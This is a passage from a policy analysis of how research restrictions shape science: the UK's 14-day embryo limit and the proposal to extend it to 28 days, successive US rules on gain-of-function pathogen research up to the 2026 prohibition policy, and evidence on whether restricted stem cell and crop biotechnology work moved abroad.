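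These reasons do not support a 14-day limit equally well. The argument from twinning supports a limit of about two weeks. The concern about pain would allow a later limit, because an embryo's first nerve cells cannot feel anything. The need for a countable limit would allow any whole number of days. The committee was looking for a compromise that would let some research continue. It did not think that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on its 14th day.

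### Licences in Britain and prohibition in Germany

Veitch reports in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that, before Parliament voted, ministers gave its members a choice between authorising experiments under strict limits and effectively banning them. A ban was therefore at least as likely an alternative to the 14-day limit as unrestricted research, and compared with a ban, the limit made research possible.

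The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research. The Act was the first law of its kind, according to the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023). To get a research licence, scientists must show that a project serves at least one of eight purposes, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage, and they must keep records proving that they stopped within the 14-day limit. They may create embryos for research only if donated ones will not do. British scientists pioneered the genetic testing of IVF embryos and did much of the early work on mitochondrial replacement, using embryos in their first week of development.

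Other countries adopted the same limit in different forms. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands put it into law, and China includes it in official ethical guidelines. In the United States, an expert panel advising the NIH endorsed the limit in 1994, but it has never been federal law. A privately funded laboratory in most states could exceed it without committing a crime.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, also passed in 1990, forbids using an embryo for any purpose other than its own preservation, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. German scientists therefore cannot destroy an embryo of any age to study it or to obtain stem cells. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 let them import embryonic stem cell lines with official permission, but only lines that existed before 1 January 2002. In 2008 parliament moved the cut-off to 1 May 2007. The German cut-off had much the same purpose as President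 Bush's, but it also applied to privately funded research. Until the 2008 amendment, German scientists also feared prosecution at home for joining foreign colleagues' work on newer lines.

Comparing Britain with Germany reveals little about the effect of the 14-day limit. British scientists have done more embryo research than German ones, but this reflects the difference between licensing the research, as Britain does within the limit, and prohibiting it, as Germany does. The comparison is also a poor measure of prohibition's effect, because Britain had a head start as the birthplace of IVF, and memories of Nazi medicine made Germans wary of embryo research long before they legislated.

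Trends within Britain are a little more informative. A companion briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports 18 projects licensed to use live human embryos. It also reports that the number of published British studies has risen steadily since 1990, even though the number of embryos patients donate to research fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019. The council has no clear explanation for why these trends differ. The 14-day limit cannot explain either trend, because it stayed the same throughout.

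Donations probably fell partly because reprogrammed adult cells reduced the demand for embryos. A British consent rule also limits donations. Patients must consent to the use of their embryos in a specific, named project, so a laboratory has to work through a clinic, and only 12 clinics, about a tenth of the total, actively recruit donors. Yet when the HFEA surveyed 188 IVF patients in 2017, 58 per cent said they would rather donate spare embryos to research than have them discarded, and 6 per cent preferred disposal. The council heard that a busy laboratory might use around 300 embryos a year, so the 2019 donations would have supplied about two such laboratories. The consent rule has probably held back British science more than the 14-day limit has, though it attracts much less debate.

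Licensing can also drive scientists away from research that the law allows. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), the fertility specialist Lord Winston said that HFEA inspectors had praised his research laboratory one year and condemned it the next, though nothing had changed. He said his colleague Kate Hardy, one of Europe's best embryologists, was so distressed that she gave up embryo research for good. If his account is right, this was a chilling effect in the strict sense. However, it is a single case described by a long-standing critic of the HFEA, and it concerns inspections, which would take place whatever the length of the limit.

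### The 2016 experiments

The 14-day limit had almost no direct effect for most of its first three decades as law, because no laboratory in any country could grow a human embryo for that long. When the limit became law, the longest anyone could manage was five or six days.

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported keeping embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that both teams ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, while the American team was following an international norm. The embryos had grown without womb tissue and did not develop normally in every respect.

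Scientists often call the two weeks after day 14 a "black box." In that period the embryo lays down its basic body plan and begins to form the heart and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Many researchers think some miscarriages start then, along with defects such as spina bifida and malformed hearts. From about day 28 they can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion, although it is scarce. For earlier stages, they depend on old collections of specimens, animals and models.

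The Nuffield Council found no published study that had taken a human embryo past day 14, even in countries where this might be legal, so the limit may not account for all the research missing since 2016. Scientists may obey the norm without a law because funders, journals and universities expect them to, or the embryos may not survive. Researchers have kept monkey embryos alive for about 27 days, which suggests that the technical obstacles are not permanent, but the method is unreliable and human embryos implant differently. The direct loss so far lies somewhere between nothing and ten years of work on a two-week stretch of development, and nobody can narrow that range much until someone tries to culture a human embryo past day 14.

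The Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity that campaigns for a longer limit, says that the current limit also discourages research it permits, because permission and funding are harder to get for projects that even approach day 14. This is plausible, since an embryo that develops its primitive streak early could turn a lawful experiment into a crime, and a careful scientist would therefore stop a day or two before the limit. However, the technical difficulty of studying the second week would produce the same gap in the literature. Critics of an extension point out that research on days 7 to 14 is still at an early stage.

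### Embryo models

Some scientists have turned to embryo models, which they grow from stem cells to imitate parts of an embryo. One kind, the gastruloid, resembles parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days but usually lacks the region where the brain forms and the tissues that an embryo needs to implant. British law has no specific rules for these models, so researchers can use them to study stages beyond the 14-day limit on real embryos.

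The limit is only part of the reason scientists have turned to embryo models. They also model the week-old embryo, even though the law lets them study real embryos at that stage, because donated embryos are scarce while stem cells are plentiful and easy to alter. Like reprogrammed cells, the models grew out of research on embryos and still depend on it. The Nuffield Council thinks models are unlikely ever to replace embryos, because scientists have to check them against real ones. The limit prevents that check for stages after day 14. An advisory paper to the HFEA gave the same reason for extending the limit.

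Guidelines came before legislation. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many funders and journals follow, asked for specialist review of models that represent a whole embryo. Its 2025 update extended oversight to all three-dimensional models and ruled out placing any of them in a womb or growing one until it might survive as a baby. In Britain, PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published a voluntary code in 2024. The debate over what should count has continued. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes an ethical framework for the research that the developmental biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed in September 2026.

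The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that a legal interpretation treating embryo models like embryos has "effectively halted" research on them in Australia. This loss is a direct effect of the law, though legislators writing about embryos had hardly planned it. In Britain the danger is more one of chilling, since a laboratory cannot rule out that a court would one day call an advanced model an embryo. The council wants Parliament to state that the two are legally distinct, forbid implanting models, and let regulators test lighter forms of oversight.

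### The proposal for 28 days

The scientific norm loosened first. Until 2021, the international society's guidelines prohibited scientists from growing embryos past 14 days. The 2021 revision dropped this prohibition without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion and left the decision to case-by-case review in countries whose laws allow such research. Shortly before the revision, according to BioEdge, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and colleagues had urged "a cautious, stepwise approach" to going past 14 days.

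The British regulator HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record a clear majority for a new fixed limit of 28 days. Scientists would have to justify each extension beyond day 14 and ask for the shortest time their research needs. Members wanted a definite limit to keep public confidence and give researchers clarity, and they noted that donated tissue becomes available after 28 days. They also heard that the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway were considering the same change. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) explains that Parliament would have to change the law, including its reference to the primitive streak, which would otherwise still stop most experiments at around day 14.

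The government has not taken this up. In July 2025 a health minister told the House of Lords there were no current plans to extend the limit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). In June 2026 another minister said there was no time to reform the Act in the current session. The public seems fairly receptive. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48 per cent favoured an extension to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep the limit and 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research altogether. The Nuffield Council, which in 2017 had seen no strong case for reviewing the limit, recommended a limit of 30 days in December 2026 after consultations that included a citizens' summit of 110 people.

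Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected at once in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She pointed out that scientists accepted the limit when it did not restrict their work and began asking for a longer one when they became able to reach it. She suggested that the limit may never have been a moral constraint, only a symbol of what the public would accept. She also warned that the public hears about the benefits from the people who want to do the research, and that embryonic stem cells have not produced the cures scientists once promised.

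The history supports her about the timing. But in the ten years since scientists first came close to the limit, laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic have stayed within it. Defenders of an extension compare the limit to a fence where society stops to consider before going further. On that view, moving the limit after long public debate is how the rule should work.

Whether the limit should move depends on why one accepted it. Someone who chose 14 days because embryos become individuals at that age has no new reason to move the limit, since that age has not changed since 1984. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her three children after fertility treatment, argued for keeping the limit on these grounds in the June debate. Someone who saw the limit as a compromise between respect for embryos and the value of research does have a new reason to reconsider it, because scientists may now be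 able to learn something from embryos older than 14 days. But such a compromise offers little assurance that the next limit would last. Once scientists can grow embryos for 30 days, they may have reasons to want 40, although the supply of donated tissue should weaken those reasons.

Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested in the same debate that Parliament could at least let ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new Act. That would spare scientists another long wait for parliamentary time, and it would also make the next limit much easier to change than the present one.

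## Pauses and bans on gain-of-function research

American limits on gain-of-function research depend on what an experiment might do to a pathogen, which the scientist may not know until the experiment is over. This makes them harder to check than a limit on the age of an embryo, which an inspector can verify by counting days. Since 2012, scientists and the US government have restricted gain-of-function research in five ways, each with a different definition of the work covered.

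| | Work covered | Known effect on projects |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium, 2012 | Making H5N1 bird flu more able to spread between mammals | A halt of about a year |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Federally funded work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease | 18 letters to 14 institutions |
| Review system, 2017 | Proposals to the health department involving enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | 4 projects reviewed by July 2025 |
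| Executive order, 2025 | Federally funded work that might make any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous | About 40 projects suspended |
| Government-wide policy, 2026 | Federally funded work with any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society | Projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended |

The four government measures worked through federal funding, so they did not bind companies that took no federal money. Separate laws, however, control who may possess the most dangerous agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

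### The voluntary moratorium of 2012

In late 2011, news spread that two research groups with NIH funding had made H5N1 bird flu able to pass between mammals. The natural virus had killed an estimated 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds. The scientists wanted to learn whether it could evolve to spread through the air between people. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published results to make a weapon.

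Leading influenza researchers responded in January 2012 by agreeing to stop such work for 60 days. They later extended the halt, which lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Like the moratorium before Asilomar, it was self-imposed by scientists, but it covered a much smaller field. Its direct effect was to delay a few laboratories by about a year, and other research on bird flu could continue.

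Work resumed under new conditions. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reported that scientists now had to meet extra requirements to get federal money for experiments with H5N1 and 14 other agents. Some advocates of tougher oversight were still unhappy. Scientists can easily check whether a virus is on a list of agents, but a list can't include undiscovered pathogens. Officials later gave this kind of gap as a reason for abandoning lists.

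### The funding pause of 2014

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government was reacting to the bird flu dispute and to a series of unrelated safety failures in its own laboratories. During the pause, it commissioned an analysis of the risks and benefits and designed a permanent system.

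The Congressional Research Service reports that the NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered. The count reflects officials' initial judgment, so it overstates how many projects stopped for the whole period. The pause allowed exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and the NIH released several projects, including studies to develop a mouse model of MERS.

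The rule fit research on animal models poorly. Scientists need animals that fall ill to test vaccines and drugs before trying them on people, and developing such an animal can require a virus that infects it better than the natural one does. An experiment meant to test a treatment can therefore meet a definition written for pandemic risks. The pause delayed the MERS work that the NIH released. Projects that stayed on the list had to wait until December 2017, more than three years after the pause began.

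Some critics thought the pause was too weak. It did not cover other families of virus or privately funded work. People still dispute whether it should have stopped an NIH-funded coronavirus project in Wuhan, although the NIH concluded that the pause did not apply to it. The pause may have been both too broad and too weak, since it applied to some studies that posed little danger to the public, while a riskier experiment on an unlisted virus could go ahead.

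### Four reviews under the 2017 system

The review system that replaced the pause was meant to let the government resume funding this research one project at a time. In January 2017, the White House science office recommended that agencies review any proposal expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen." This meant a pathogen that could spread widely and cause serious disease, and that someone had made more transmissible or more harmful. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, adopted a review procedure that December and was the only department to do so.

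The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the NIH had referred only four projects to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) under the procedure by July 2025. The reviewers approved three after the scientists changed them or removed parts, and HHS did not fund the fourth. By comparison, the NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that used the agents on the government's older list.

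People who wanted stricter controls could reasonably ask why only four projects had reached the department. One possible reason is that the definition was narrow, since most research on dangerous pathogens does not try to make them more dangerous. Another is that scientists changed their plans before departmental review. A committee at the NIH's infectious disease institute screened proposals first. If it thought one needed departmental review, the applicants could go through with the review, remove the work in question or submit a new proposal. A scientist who removed the disputed experiment at that stage would not be counted among the four. The low count is therefore compatible with both weak oversight and a good deal of lost research.

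The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, one of the department's own agencies, funds the development of vaccines and treatments. Its guidance was to refuse any outside proposal that involved gain-of-function research, even though the 2017 rules allowed such work after review. The agency may have considered it a poor use of a budget meant for finished medicines, but its refusal shows that a funder can restrict more research than the government's policy does.

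The reviews also suggest that scientists can't always switch to safer methods. For two of the four projects, the reviewers recommended changes that would lower the risk and raise the benefit, but they found no feasible, less risky way to answer the same question. Such recommendations are closer to the NIH's containment levels for recombinant DNA than to a ban. The system's weakness was that outsiders could hardly tell whether it worked. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS standardize the terms it used to identify projects for review and publish more about how reviewers reached decisions. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

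### The order of May 2025 and the suspended projects

A broader replacement for the 2017 system was ready by 2024. According to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* news report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the new rules would require special review for more studies but were narrower than a version proposed the year before. Universities spent a year preparing for the rules, which were due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

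On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the existing federal rules on gain-of-function research within 120 days. It also imposed much tighter restrictions in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the order called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and in others with inadequate oversight, and for a suspension of such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. The order defined this research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making it more harmful or more transmissible, whether or not the agent could start a pandemic.

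Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. NIH's *Implementation Update* also told grant holders to review their current research and identify anything that might fit the definition. In June the NIH began suspending projects, and according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the suspensions extended to collaborations that received no NIH money. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in July that it was unclear whether research covered by the abandoned 2024 policy was still subject to the older rules that policy was meant to replace.

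The NIH ended up suspending about 40 projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, states that about half of them involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so experts do not usually consider it a likely source of a sudden, dangerous outbreak. The definition probably covered so many of these projects because it included research on treatment resistance. Resistance is one of the main problems in treating tuberculosis, and scientists have to study it to overcome it.

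Other suspensions puzzled scientists because the projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. The NIH later suspended at least several more studies.

The order directly caused the loss of these projects, even if officials misjudged some of them, because the NIH told the scientists to stop. The suspension also lasted far longer than the order implied. A new policy was due in early September 2025 but did not appear until July 2026, more than ten months late. A laboratory can keep its staff and samples more easily through a four-month gap than through one of more than a year, and scientists could not have known in 2025 how long the gap would be.

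### Seven prohibited outcomes

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaced all the earlier review systems. It prohibits federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

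- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or better able to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
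- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The policy's examples include a rush of hospital patients that overwhelms the health system and trade losses in an important farm product.

The policy has no list of agents. It defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or equipment, or damage natural resources, which includes a mold that attacks wheat as well as Ebola virus. The second condition is therefore the main difference between prohibited research and ordinary microbiology, and applying it requires predictions about society as well as about an experiment.

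Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is a category between prohibited and ordinary research, covering work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and serious harm. The government may fund it only after an independent review body confirms that it does not fall under the ban. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for public health emergencies and urgent matters of national security. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organization that the government considers a concern. This exemption may displace some biological research from laboratory experiments to modeling. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House science office will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

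Scientists have to identify covered work themselves. Before applying for a federal grant in the life sciences, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution must analyze its risks and benefits before submitting it. After the grant arrives, a scientist whose results suggest that the work may have become prohibited research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

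The penalties include the loss of current federal funding and a ban of up to five years on new federal life sciences funding. They can apply to a researcher who fails "to recognize and report" an unexpected result as well as to one who conceals it. Officials may also treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the whole institution. A university that takes federal life sciences money must check all its research in the field, including work funded by companies and charities, and report any covered projects each year.

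Agencies had 90 days from 20 July 2026 to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance. The NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December. Harvard Medical School still had the policy on the watchlist in *Immediate*, its list of regulatory changes, and advised institutions to keep monitoring for guidance. The list includes NIH notices from as late as 16 November.

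The missing guidance matters most to the scientists whose work the NIH suspended in 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that NIH will lift the suspension and process their projects only once both the guidance and the review body are in place. Some of these scientists have been waiting for about a year and a half. If the review body finds that a project never met the definition, the scientist will have lost that time though the government never found the work too dangerous.

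### How a vague definition deters permitted work

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long called for stricter controls on research that could start a pandemic. In 2025 he cautiously supported the executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts warned that its vague wording could stop useful, low-risk studies. The 2026 policy worried him more. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive." His doubts deserve particular weight because he shares the policy's aim.

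The two conditions explain how both could happen. A strict official could decide that almost any change to a pathogen might lead to serious harm, since the policy uses the word "could" without giving a probability. A lenient official could decide that a well-run laboratory would never let the agent escape, so hardly any experiment would meet the second condition. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, which excludes possible but highly unlikely outcomes, but it does not specify how likely an outcome must be to count as non-trivial.

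Other passages are hard to reconcile. Scientists must halt a project if it has the potential to meet the definition of potential dangerous research, so the rule covers work that only might be potentially dangerous. The policy lets the government fund such research after review, yet states that the required safety plan is not a plan for allowing it. A footnote directs scientists to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm but doesn't specify how much benefit would be enough. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told *Science* that this part was too broad and possibly confusing.

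A definition like this can deter scientists even if officials eventually apply it sensibly. Suppose a laboratory receives $4 million a year in federal grants and is considering an experiment worth $1 million a year for three years. Its director believes the experiment is allowed but sees a 15 per cent chance that officials will disagree and impose the maximum penalty, five years without federal money. The expected gain from the experiment is 85 per cent of $3 million, or $2.55 million. The expected loss is 15 per cent of $20 million in grants, or $3 million. Because the expected loss is larger, the director drops the experiment.

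The university may be even more cautious, because a penalty could extend to all of its federal money for the life sciences. If it receives $400 million a year, losing five years of funding would cost it $2 billion, and a one-in-600 chance of that loss outweighs the value of the experiment. Officials might never punish a whole university so severely, but its lawyers have no past cases to reassure them.

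The review body could reduce this fear once it starts work. A scientist who is unsure could then declare a project and ask for a ruling, which would turn a possible chilling effect into a delay. But scientists have an incentive to declare too much. Someone who declares a project that isn't covered loses a few months, while someone who fails to declare a covered project risks the penalties. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. If many scientists declare their work just to avoid punishment, the queue and the delays will grow.

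Clearer wording would not solve the whole problem. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that researchers often run experiments because they cannot predict the results. The ban covers research that "achieves" one of the outcomes as well as research that seeks it, so a scientist can start a permitted project and end up with a prohibited one. Microbiologists often cannot leave a margin as easily as embryologists, who can stop an experiment a day early to avoid breaching the 14-day limit.

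Gronvall also told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. The claim about intent is hard to support, because the policy exempts medical countermeasures and has a fast route for emergencies. Her prediction of a chilling effect is much stronger, because a vague definition, personal responsibility and a severe penalty would together chill research even under a well-meaning government.

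### The government's case for a prohibition

The argument for a ban starts from the size of the possible harm. An accident with most laboratory materials injures the people nearby, but one with a transmissible virus could affect people in every country. GAO found broad agreement in the literature that the research can pose safety and security risks. None of the sources it reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research, though some considered it a possible origin of COVID-19. A supporter of precaution would reply that waiting for a definite case would defeat the purpose of a ban.

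In the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. According to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, he added that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research is greatly beneficial and that the framework reserves the closest scrutiny for work that could create extraordinary risks. He has also argued that agencies should no longer evaluate their own work. There is some support for that complaint, since the NIH decided which of its own projects to refer under the 2017 system, and only four were referred in total.

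There is also a good argument for dropping the list of agents. A definition based on consequences can cover a new pathogen on the day someone discovers it. No list written before the pandemic could have named the virus that causes COVID-19, because it was still unknown. The NIH's draft biosafety policy rests on similar reasoning. Without a list, however, each scientist has to judge whether the definition covers their work.

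How much benefit the ban prevents depends on how useful the prohibited research is, and experts are divided on that. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of them called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had helped scientists quickly test whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. An opponent said companies develop medicines against threats found in nature, and a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never arise in nature.

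Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Some of the articles that GAO reviewed credited the research only if it led directly to an approved product, while others counted any study that added to knowledge a later vaccine depended on. Few basic studies in any field would pass the first test, so it is too strict. The second is too generous because safer research might have supplied the same knowledge. One report that GAO reviewed concluded that some of the knowledge could not have come from other methods, and the department's reviewers found the same in two of their four cases.

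These arguments apply mainly to the most dangerous experiments, such as making bird flu more transmissible. They do little to justify suspending research on tuberculosis or antibodies, where the potential harm is much smaller and the medical purpose is clearer. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an ASM statement warning that the policy defines several categories so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Segal said the government should instead pay for facilities and training that make the work safer. A narrower ban combined with the independent review body would address most of the government's concerns and stop much less research.

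### Counting the lost research

The evidence of harm to research from these measures is mostly project counts and testimony. The counts give a minimum number of affected projects, but counts of letters, referrals and suspensions measure different things. The ratio of forty suspensions under the 2025 order to four reviews under the 2017 system therefore does not measure the relative harm of the two policies.

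The counts also don't show how much each project mattered. Stopping a grant may end one experiment in a laboratory with plenty of other work, or it may end a young scientist's career. The testimony provides some of this information, but most of it comes from scientists who depend on federal money or from officials defending their own policy. Much of the criticism of the 2026 policy also consists of predictions made within days of its release.

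Controlled estimates, like the one Furman and colleagues made for stem cells, are scarce. A study of the 2014 pause could compare research on influenza, SARS and MERS with research on viruses outside the pause. But the pause affected so few projects that losing them might not noticeably change the total number of influenza papers. Funding for each virus also rises and falls with outbreaks, so the two groups would probably have followed different trends even without the pause. And virologists who moved to unrestricted viruses would have raised output in the comparison group.

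The effects of the 2025 order and the 2026 policy are even harder to study, because both apply to all pathogens and leave no similar unaffected field for comparison. The NIH was also making many other changes at the time. According to Harvard Medical School's list of the changes, since September 2025 each investigator may submit only six applications a year, and reviewers now discuss only about a third of applications. New rules for foreign partners probably affect infectious disease research more than most fields, since many of these diseases are most common abroad. A fall in pathogen research after 2025 could result from the order, the policy or any of these other changes.

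A survey like Levine's of stem cell scientists would be more practical. It could ask separately about experiments that the NIH stopped and those that scientists or their universities dropped on their own. The policy will also create records that earlier measures did not. Agencies must keep the written statements from applicants, and the review body must report each year on its recommendations. If applicants declare many projects and the body clears nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that the definition is too vague.

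## Whether restricted work moved abroad

Counts of suspended American projects cannot show whether scientists in other countries ran the same experiments. Opponents of a restriction often predict that the work will move abroad, and this is easy to defend afterwards because most fields grow somewhere in the years after any rule.

To establish that a rule drove research abroad, evidence is needed that the work declined in the country with the rule, that it grew elsewhere after the rule was introduced or people began to expect it, and that the rule caused the shift. Causation is usually the hardest to establish, since foreign laboratories may have been growing anyway. When the work is dangerous, it also matters whether the new site had weaker safeguards. Gilbert's insulin team left Cambridge for Porton Down because of a local ban, but it worked there at the containment level the American guidelines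 required.

### Stem cells

The best data are on the American funding limit for embryonic stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues searched a large database of peer-reviewed articles and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. They compared these with about 64,000 papers on other stem cells and 13,813 on RNA interference, a field that Furman and colleagues also used for comparison. They counted each paper once for every country where it had an author. They grouped the countries by policy into 34 permissive ones, such as Britain, China and Israel, and ten restrictive ones, such as Germany, France and Japan, and treated the United States separately.

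| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of research was not smaller for embryonic stem cells than for the other two fields, which suggests that the limit did not drive research out of the United States. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the limit had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The restrictive countries' share was 17 percentage points lower in embryonic stem cell research than in other stem cell research, while the permissive countries' share was 11 points higher. If the permissive countries took share from other countries, they more likely took it from Germany and Japan than from the United States.

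However, a twelve-year average can hide a temporary loss. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so almost all the papers in the total came later. Vakili and colleagues also found that American output lagged behind permissive countries' output until about 2005, which is consistent with the shortfall that Furman and colleagues measured in 2002 and 2003.

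American scientists may also have avoided the limit by working with foreign colleagues. Almost 30 per cent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that this collaboration was a hedge against restrictions at home.

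In their own data, permissive countries produced about 4.9 times as many papers on embryonic stem cells as restrictive countries did, but about 1.5 times as many in each of the comparison fields. Americans therefore chose partners in permissive countries no more often than the number of available partners would predict. The pattern probably reflects German and Japanese law more than American funding.

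The evidence of movement is better for one small part of the field, the making of new cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted 993 papers by subject. The American share of research on deriving new lines fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 per cent in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27.3 per cent in 2006–2008. The British and Chinese shares each rose by about 17 percentage points in 2002–2005 and fell back in 2006–2008. Meanwhile, the American share of research on turning stem cells into other cell types kept growing.

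The Bush rule plausibly explains this, since American scientists had less reason to make new lines that they could not use with federal money. But the American shares in the first two periods represent only two papers and five papers, respectively. Moon and Cho also point out that 26 of the 37 American papers on derivation had foreign co-authors, a much higher proportion than in other stem cell work. Both American papers from 1998–2001 had foreign co-authors too, so this collaboration does not seem to have begun with the rule.

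A restriction can also increase foreign research without any American scientist or project moving abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people described regenerative medicine as a strategic field because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cells. This is some of the most direct evidence that the American rule encouraged work elsewhere, but interviews cannot show how much.

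The clearest movement was within the United States. Publications followed similar trends in all the states until about 2007, then rose quickly in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never funded it. California produced 30 per cent of the papers and Massachusetts 12 per cent.

### BASF's move to North Carolina

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant science unit from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. According to eFeedLink (2012), the staff at Limburgerhof would fall from 157 to 11, and BASF would close two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that the unit would lose about 140 jobs, many of which would go to the United States or to other divisions in Berlin and Belgium.

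Critics of European regulation often cite BASF's move and sometimes exaggerate it. Stuart Smyth, who writes in favor of crop biotechnology, says BASF announced it was relocating all of its research in the field. But the company's statement, reproduced in Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*, named its main research sites as Raleigh and two EU cities, Ghent and Berlin.

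BASF mainly blamed the market. Stefan Marcinowski, a member of its board, said the technology lacked acceptance "from the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", so it made no business sense to develop products only for European fields. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) quotes the unit's head, Peter Eckes, blaming "the regulatory conditions" as well as the social and political climate. The entomologist Alan Dewar pointed to vandalism, complaining in Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe to the US* that judges were too lenient with protesters who destroyed field trials.

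The timing does not show which reason mattered most. BASF moved almost eight years after the EU resumed approvals and two years after the EU approved the company's potato, Amflora. That approval had taken more than a decade, so the company had good reason to expect more delays, but it had also spent two years trying to sell the potato to a reluctant public.

Some of the research Europe lost ended instead of moving abroad. Spudman (2012) reports that BASF stopped developing Amflora and two other starch potatoes for Europe, along with Fortuna, a potato that resists late blight. The company ended these projects because the potatoes were meant for European farmers, so an American laboratory had no more reason to continue the work than a German one. When a crop has to suit local fields and buyers, a hostile market is more likely to end the research than to send it abroad.

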